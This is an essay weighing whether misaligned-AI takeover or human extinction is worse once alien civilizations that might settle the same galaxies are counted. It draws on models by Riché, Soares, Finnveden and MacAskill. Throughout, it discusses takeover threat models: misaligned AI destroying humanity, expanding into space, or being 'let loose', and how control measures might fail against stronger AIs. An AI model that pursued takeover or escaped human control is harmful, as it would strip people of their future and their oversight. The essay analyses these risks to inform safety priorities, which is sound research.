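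*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written debate on whether to work on preventing extinction or on improving the future if we survive. In it, MacAskill distinguishes human extinction, which leaves no humans or descendants of humans, from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life from Earth, including AI. A takeover may cause human extinction, but not total extinction as long as the AI survives. Only total extinction leaves the space to others, so "extinction" means total extinction from here on.

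### Three futures for the same space

Suppose a civilization from Earth could settle 100 galaxies. Measure the value of each on a scale where an empty galaxy is worth 0 and a galaxy settled by humans with aligned AI is worth H = 1. A galaxy that a misaligned AI from Earth takes is worth M. If nothing expands from Earth, others settle a share s of the 100 galaxies, the replacement share. Aliens with aligned AI make up a fraction q of these successors, and their galaxies are worth A each. The other successors are misaligned AIs built by aliens, and their galaxies are worth N each. On average, a galaxy that Earth leaves alone is then worth

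$$X = s\,[qA + (1-q)N]$$

Compared with an aligned future, a takeover lowers the value of each galaxy by H − M. This loss doesn't depend on N, so it would be the same even if every misaligned AI in the universe would do exactly as much good or harm as Earth's (M = N). An alien-built AI may produce nearly the same value as Earth's misaligned AI, but neither would produce as much as humans with an aligned one.

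The substitution claim does affect how a takeover compares with extinction, because misaligned alien AIs would take some of the space that extinction leaves. If M = N, the difference between the two is

$$X - M = sqA - [1 - s(1-q)]\,M$$

Riché's best guess for s is 0.84. Suppose aligned aliens are half as good as humans by human standards (A = 0.5), misaligned AIs are worth nothing (M = N = 0), and two-thirds of the successors are aligned. After extinction, aligned aliens settle 56 of the 100 galaxies, misaligned alien AIs settle 28, and 16 stay empty. The total value is 56 × 0.5 = 28, or 0.28 per galaxy, compared with zero after a takeover. Relative to an aligned future, the value lost per galaxy is therefore 0.72 after extinction and 1 after a takeover.

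If the substitution claim is right and all misaligned AIs are worth the same, the 28 galaxies that alien-built AIs would get after extinction would be worth just as much under Earth's AI, so only the other 72 matter to the comparison. Those 72 would hold 28 units of value after extinction and 72M after a takeover. A takeover would therefore be better than extinction only if M were above 28/72, or about 0.39.

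If only a tenth of the successors are aligned, aligned aliens settle about 8 galaxies. Extinction is then worth 0.04 per galaxy, and the gap between it and a takeover almost disappears. Small differences between misaligned AIs can then make a takeover better than extinction. If Earth's AI is worth 0.2, perhaps because it keeps some human values, while alien-built ones are still worth nothing, a takeover is worth 0.2, compared with 0.04 for extinction. If both kinds of AI are worth 0.2, the outcomes are nearly equal, at 0.20 for a takeover and 0.19 for extinction.

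When misaligned AIs are worse than nothing, extinction also has the advantage of leaving some galaxies empty. If M = N = −0.2 and a tenth of the successors are aligned, a takeover is worth −0.2 per galaxy and extinction is worth about −0.11.

Discussions of the long-term future often put extinction and takeover in the same category. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) counts both as existential catastrophes, meaning events that permanently destroy most of the future's potential. In one example, a misaligned AI creates a future of almost no value but preserves humans, much as humans have preserved giant pandas. The paper also measures a future by the difference that life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. By that measure, extinction scores 0 because nothing from Earth makes any further difference. If two-thirds of the successors are aligned and misaligned AIs are worth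 nothing, an aligned future scores 0.72 and a takeover scores −0.28. The takeover score is negative because the AI would displace aliens who might have done something good.

### How often aliens succeed at alignment

The figure of two-thirds comes from Soares, who guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. Soares calls this a wild guess, based mostly on a sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard". Some species may be smarter or better coordinated than humans at the same level of technology. A hive mind, for example, might find alignment easier because it wouldn't need to rush.

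The same guess roughly explains how Soares and Bensinger split the 80% chance that humans without superintelligence lose this region of space. A third of 80% is about 27%, close to the 30% they give to misaligned alien AIs.

The share of species that fail can differ from the share of settled galaxies that go to misaligned AIs, because some of those AIs may never leave home. If a third of species fail and half of their AIs stay home, then out of every 100 alien civilizations about 67 expand with aligned AI and 17 are replaced by an AI that expands, so q is about 0.8. It would be lower if aligned aliens tended to leave more of space untouched than misaligned AIs did.

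Soares is much more pessimistic about humans than about aliens, which matters because humans could survive and still fail to align their AI. If humans avoid extinction and then align their AI with probability p, their future is worth pH + (1 − p)M on average, which equals p when H is 1 and M is 0. If extinction is worth 0.28, survival is better for the distant galaxies only when p is above 28%. The calculation leaves out everyone now living, whom extinction would kill.

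Soares nevertheless rejects the idea that humanity should destroy itself and hope that aliens take over, mainly because he and Bensinger rank a random alien species far below humans with aligned AI. On their view, 0.5 is probably much too high for A. If A is 0.01, extinction is worth only 0.0056 per galaxy, and survival is better as long as p is above about half a percent. Soares also estimates that humans could reach everything within about 250 million light-years before any aliens do, so what happens to that space matters a great deal even if those aliens are friendly.

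### How much of the space others would take

Riché's *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* (2025) takes its estimate of s from simulations by Tristan Cook, described in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*. The simulations cover "grabby" civilizations, which expand at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly change the space they control. Riché measured the area under one of Cook's graphs by counting pixels and found that if humanity didn't expand, about 16% of its potential space would be lost and the remaining 84% would go to other civilizations.

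This figure depends on how people should make decisions. Causal decision theory counts only what a decision causes, while evidential decision theory also counts what the decision is evidence for. If the universe is large enough, it may contain exact copies of Earth, and whatever you decide, your copies decide too. When civilizations are common, there are more copies, so more depends on each decision. Someone who follows evidential decision theory therefore gives extra weight to the possibility that the universe is crowded.

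Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sparse universe and a crowded one are equally likely, and that the crowded one contains ten times as many copies of Earth. In the sparse universe, Earth's civilization gets 100 galaxies that nobody else could reach. In the crowded one it gets 50, and others would have settled 45 of them anyway. Someone who counts only Earth's own galaxies finds that others would replace 45 out of 150, or 30%. Someone who has the same evidence about aliens but also counts the copies' galaxies finds that others would replace 450 out of 600, or 75%.

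In the real universe, the gap can be much wider. Riché also uses Finnveden's earlier, more conservative estimates of how common civilizations are. The table shows the value of extinction per galaxy for each estimate of s, assuming aligned aliens are worth 0.5 and misaligned AIs are worth nothing.

| Decision theory and model | Replacement share | Value if q = 2/3 | Value if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
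| Causal, Finnveden | at most 1% | at most 0.003 | at most 0.0005 |
| Causal, Cook | at most 50% | at most 0.17 | at most 0.025 |
| Evidential, Finnveden | 64% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Evidential, Cook | 84% | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Under causal decision theory and with Finnveden's numbers, there are almost no successors to consider, and a takeover by a worthless AI is about as bad as extinction. Riché argues that someone unsure which theory is right should mostly follow evidential decision theory, because far more is at stake if a huge number of copies make the same decisions. This argument gives a theory a lot of influence because it makes the stakes large, and someone who finds evidential decision theory implausible could reasonably reject the argument.

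Two other considerations change s in opposite directions. Riché thinks the delay before the aliens arrived could be anything from nothing to 40 billion years, and some stars would burn out in that time. Riché roughly guesses that this would waste about 6% of the resources, lowering the 84% to 79%. On the other hand, Earth will probably stay habitable for another one or two billion years, so after human extinction another species might evolve, build its own AI and settle much of the same space. At the symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen found it reasonably plausible that this wouldn't happen, because a technological culture like ours may be unlikely to evolve again.

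### An estimate that takeover is three times as bad

In an earlier Effective Altruism Forum discussion about aliens colonizing Earth's region of space, one commenter compared extinction and takeover using simpler numbers, starting from Finnveden's estimate of how crowded the universe is. That estimate relies on the self-indication assumption, which says that your own existence is evidence for theories on which more observers like you exist. The assumption makes life look common, while the absence of visible aliens limits how common it can be. Together, they give a fairly specific estimate.

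Finnveden calculated that settlers from Earth would on average find 95% of the space within their reach already taken. If they never set out, others would eventually take about 70% of the remaining 5%, and about 30% of it would stay empty. The 95% is lost to Earth in every case, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The commenter then made three assumptions: whoever reaches a galaxy first can keep it, a misaligned AI's galaxies are worth no more and no less than empty ones, and aliens' galaxies are worth as much as humans'. Extinction then loses 30% of the value of the space that Earth would have settled, and a takeover loses all of it:

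$$\frac{H-M}{H-X} = \frac{1-0}{1-0.7} \approx 3.3$$

On these assumptions, preventing a takeover is about three times as good as preventing extinction. The commenter added that this factor would be smaller if aliens were worth less than humans or if the misaligned AI were worth something, and larger if the AI were worse than empty space. If the AI were worth 0.4, the factor would fall to 2.

The estimate depends mostly on its assumption about aliens, which treats all the successors, including any misaligned AIs, as equal in value to humans with aligned AI. If a third of the successors are misaligned and worthless, and the aligned ones are worth 0.5, the factor drops from 3.3 to 1.3. If only a tenth are aligned, it is about 1.04. The estimate also assumes that humans who avoid extinction go on to align their AI. If they are less likely to do so, preventing extinction is worth less and the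 factor rises again.

Even a small difference in value between takeover and extinction can matter when reducing one risk slightly increases the other. In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden imagines aliens who shift their efforts so that their risk of AI takeover falls by 0.1 percentage points and their risk of extinction from other causes rises by 0.1001. Catastrophe becomes slightly more likely overall, but Finnveden thinks the change might be worthwhile because it would leave space empty instead of under an AI's control. If extinction is worth 0.28 and takeover is worth nothing, the gain is 0.1 × 0.28 = 0.028 points and the loss is 0.0001 × 0.72 = 0.00007 points.

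### Riché's model of what to work on

Riché combines two hypotheses. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that others would settle most of the space that humanity could settle, and Riché treats it as 84% correct because s is 0.84. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that other space-faring civilizations would on average produce about as much value per unit of resources as one from Earth. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, Riché assumes that humanity is typical unless there is evidence that it is strongly abnormal.

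Together they give the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, that little value is lost if no civilization expands from Earth. Riché uses 90% for the similarity hypothesis, so other civilizations would recover 0.84 × 0.90, or about 75%, of the value of Earth's civilization. The 90% is very uncertain and slightly below Riché's best guess of 95% to 99%. Riché gives an 80% chance that the true ratio of alien value to human value is between 0.25 and 2. With s at 0.84, that range puts the recovered share between 21% and 168%. If the share is above 100%, the universe would be better off if Earth's civilization never expanded.

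In the model, an aligned civilization from Earth is worth 1 and a misaligned AI is worth 0. The optimistic scenario gives alignment a 50% chance. Half of misaligned AIs expand in Riché's calculations, so there is a 50% chance that an aligned civilization expands from Earth, a 25% chance that a misaligned one does and a 25% chance that nothing does. Two-thirds of the expanding civilizations are aligned, so their average value is 0.67. If nothing expands from Earth, aliens recover 75% of that average, or 0.5.

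The value of an intervention depends on which outcomes it exchanges:

- Turning an expanding misaligned AI into an aligned one gains 1.
- Keeping a misaligned AI from expanding gains 0.5, because aliens get the space.
- Preventing extinction gains 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, because the survivors might still fail at alignment. Without aliens it would gain 0.67.

In the pessimistic scenario, alignment has a 1% chance of success, so expanding civilizations from Earth are worth only 0.02 on average, and leaving the space to aliens is worth 0.015. Aligning an AI still gains 1, but stopping a misaligned AI from expanding gains very little.

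Riché assumes that a given effort can shift a probability most when it is near 50% and much less when it is near 0% or 100%. The figures below adjust for this and give each intervention's value as a percentage of the best one's. "No recovery" means that aliens would recover none of the lost value.

| Intervention | Optimistic, no recovery | Optimistic, 75% recovery | Pessimistic, no recovery | Pessimistic, 75% recovery |
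|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent extinction from nuclear or biological weapons | 56% | 14% | 26% | 6% |
| Keep a misaligned AI from expanding | 0% | 56% | 0% | 19% |
| Make it likelier that an expanding civilization is aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split effort equally between preventing extinction and improving alignment | 78% | 57% | 63% | 53% |

Alignment work ranks first in every column, and the largest changes are in the first two rows. When aliens recover 75% of the value, preventing extinction becomes a quarter as valuable, while keeping a misaligned AI at home goes from worthless to a serious option. By Riché's count, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave 4.0% of its 2024 grants to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from AI. The reduction in the value of preventing extinction applies only to the distant future, so preventing a pandemic would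 be just as valuable as before to the people it might kill.

The ranking also depends on how likely aliens are assumed to be to succeed at alignment. Riché gives them nearly the same average prospects as Earth, so in the pessimistic scenario they usually fail too. Soares's guesses combine a pessimistic view of humans with a more optimistic one of aliens. If Earth has a 1% chance of alignment but extinction is worth 0.28 instead of 0.015, keeping a misaligned AI from expanding becomes about 19 times as valuable. By Riché's method it would score 0.07, compared with 0.019 for alignment work, making it the best of the four interventions. Riché recognizes that work to prevent such expansion should appeal especially to people who think humanity is unusually bad at alignment or has unusually worrying values.

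Keeping an AI at home is also the intervention whose value depends most on whether misaligned AIs are near substitutes, since it replaces M with X. Suppose only a tenth of the successors are aligned. If Earth's misaligned AI is worth 0.2 and misaligned alien-built ones are worth nothing, keeping the AI at home does harm, because it replaces galaxies worth 0.2 with galaxies worth 0.04. If both kinds of misaligned AI are worth 0.2, it makes almost no difference.

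Riché suggests that developers could always train an AI first toward the values they would want it to have if it turned out misaligned, such as no interest in space. If they later found they could control it, they could change those values to the ones they wanted. This would work only if the early training survived whatever made the AI misaligned.

Some safety work could backfire in this model. Methods for controlling early misaligned AIs would mostly stop weak ones, which are the most likely to die out after destroying humanity and so leave the space to aliens. If humans stopped a weak AI and then lost to a stronger one a few years later, the stronger one might settle the space itself. Riché thinks such work is pretty unlikely to do more harm than good overall, but doesn't rule it out.

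### Letting an AI loose or leaving the space to aliens

At the symposium on 17 March 2025, Riché asked the invited speakers for the best arguments against the saturation and similarity hypotheses. Tyler John, an AI researcher and adviser to philanthropists, found similarity implausible, though he found saturation plausible if there are other agents within reach. He argued that he can influence what humans do with the future but not what aliens do, and that the best futures are much better than middling ones. Riché answered that the hypothesis concerns the average value of each civilization's future, not who can influence it. John replied that he had understood this, but that human futures vary a great deal and he can help steer toward the good ones.

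John then asked whether releasing a misaligned AI would be much like letting another civilization take over. It isn't obvious why someone who is content to leave humanity's galaxies to aliens with unknown values should object to leaving them to machines from Earth.

The three-future comparison puts a number on Riché's answer that misaligned AIs don't come from the same distribution as civilizations. If an alien-built misaligned AI is worth as much as Earth's, the difference between leaving a galaxy to a random successor and giving it to Earth's misaligned AI is

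$$qA + (1-q)M - M = q(A - M)$$

John's comparison therefore holds if aliens almost never succeed at alignment, or if aligned aliens are worth no more than misaligned AIs. Otherwise, releasing a misaligned AI is like choosing an alien civilization that is certain to fail at alignment. If two-thirds of the successors are aligned and worth 0.5 per galaxy, and misaligned AIs are worth nothing, the expected loss is about 0.33 per galaxy. Riché considers releasing a misaligned AI strongly negative.

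The speakers also disagreed about M. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that a takeover would lead to many conscious AIs. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, expected a single AI that wasn't conscious and valued nothing that humans value. On MacAskill's view, M could be high enough to narrow the gap if those AIs were happy, but the gap would widen if they were mostly miserable.

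MacAskill told Riché that the likelihood of aliens settling the space had been a reason to favor improving the future over preventing extinction. He asked whether it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Riché agreed that it would, unless the universe is more crowded than current best guesses suggest. It might be more crowded if intelligent life can arise around red dwarfs, small stars that burn for 100 billion years or more.

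MacAskill was also sympathetic to treating Earth as typical, for civilizations that AIs build as well as for those that humans build. But he thought this was hard to combine with the belief that people can improve the future. Suppose Earth's future is worth V, and a great effort could raise it to V+. It would be arbitrary to assume that the alien future is worth V and not V+, since the aliens might have made the effort too. He preferred to ask how humanity's prospects compare with those of a civilization picked at random. Riché thought the problem was small as long as people can barely predict how their actions will affect the far future, but accepted that it could become large for someone choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI.

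The same objection applies to misaligned AIs. MacAskill listed making AI-controlled futures better as one of four ways to help the long-term future. If developers can improve what a misaligned AI would do, they can raise M without affecting N. Someone who knows nothing about how either civilization built its AI might treat Earth's AI and an alien one as interchangeable, but someone who knows that Earth prepared for failure would not. MacAskill expects this kind of preparation to remain extraordinarily neglected, because very few people care what happens after an AI has killed everyone.

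Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, pointed out that Earth's descendants could do more than take space from aliens. They might also help or harm the aliens, or be harmed in a conflict with them. The three-future comparison counts only what happens in the space Earth could settle. If a misaligned AI from Earth also attacked its alien neighbors, the loss from the takeover would be greater than H − M.

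### Cooperating with distant AIs

The evidential reasoning that makes s large might also change how much H, M and A are worth to us. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL, is the idea that helping agents with different values is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help promote your values. Suppose your group and another are competing for influence on Earth. If your group stops fighting and works on something both groups want, the other group may well be doing the same on a distant planet where the positions are reversed. Your values lose a little influence here and gain some there, and both planets get the shared benefit.

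ECL gives people a reason to care more about what aliens value, which makes extinction less bad. Finnveden expects the effect to be small. Aliens would probably leave about a third of humanity's space empty, so extinction would remove a third of the value even for someone who cared about alien values as much as human ones. Finnveden would also be surprised if ECL justified giving random alien values more than half the weight of one's own. If aliens settled two-thirds of the space and each of their galaxies counted half as much as a human one, extinction would still remove two-thirds of the value.

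ECL might similarly make a takeover less bad, by giving people a reason to care about the values of distant misaligned AIs. This is more speculative, because human decisions would have to be evidence about what those AIs decide. The AIs' minds and the choices they face probably differ from humans' more than aliens' do. The AIs might also have no interest in what happens outside their own region, or reject this way of reasoning. Finnveden again doubts that ECL would reduce the value of preventing a takeover by more than half. Because ECL might reduce the value of preventing either extinction or takeover, the effects also partly cancel out for anyone deciding which of them to work on.

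Any benefit to distant AIs depends on what Earth's misaligned AI wants. Finnveden's argument requires that many distant AIs would endorse its values. If misaligned AIs everywhere wanted hydrogen, one that filled Earth's region with hydrogen would benefit all the others. But a paperclip maximizer from Earth would do almost nothing for a distant AI that wanted to calculate pi. Two misaligned futures that are equally worthless to humans can therefore differ in how much they benefit AIs elsewhere, depending on how much the AIs' goals converge.

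Finnveden sees more promise in influencing how a misaligned AI would treat others. ECL could plausibly make it 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that such an AI treats alien civilizations well, for instance by seeking agreements that benefit both sides. Giving the AI goals that distant misaligned AIs would approve of is much harder, and Finnveden finds it difficult to tell which changes would help and which would harm.

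A misaligned AI that accepted ECL might also treat humans better. If some distant agents cared enough about civilizations like Earth's, the AI might leave humans the solar system instead of killing them. About 10<sup>22</sup> stars are within reach, so if value is proportional to space, this would add almost nothing to M. MacAskill doubts this proportionality, finding it hard to believe that a flourishing society confined to the solar system would have less than one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of all possible value. If such a society would achieve most of the possible value, a takeover that spared it would reduce value far less than the loss of nearly every star suggests.
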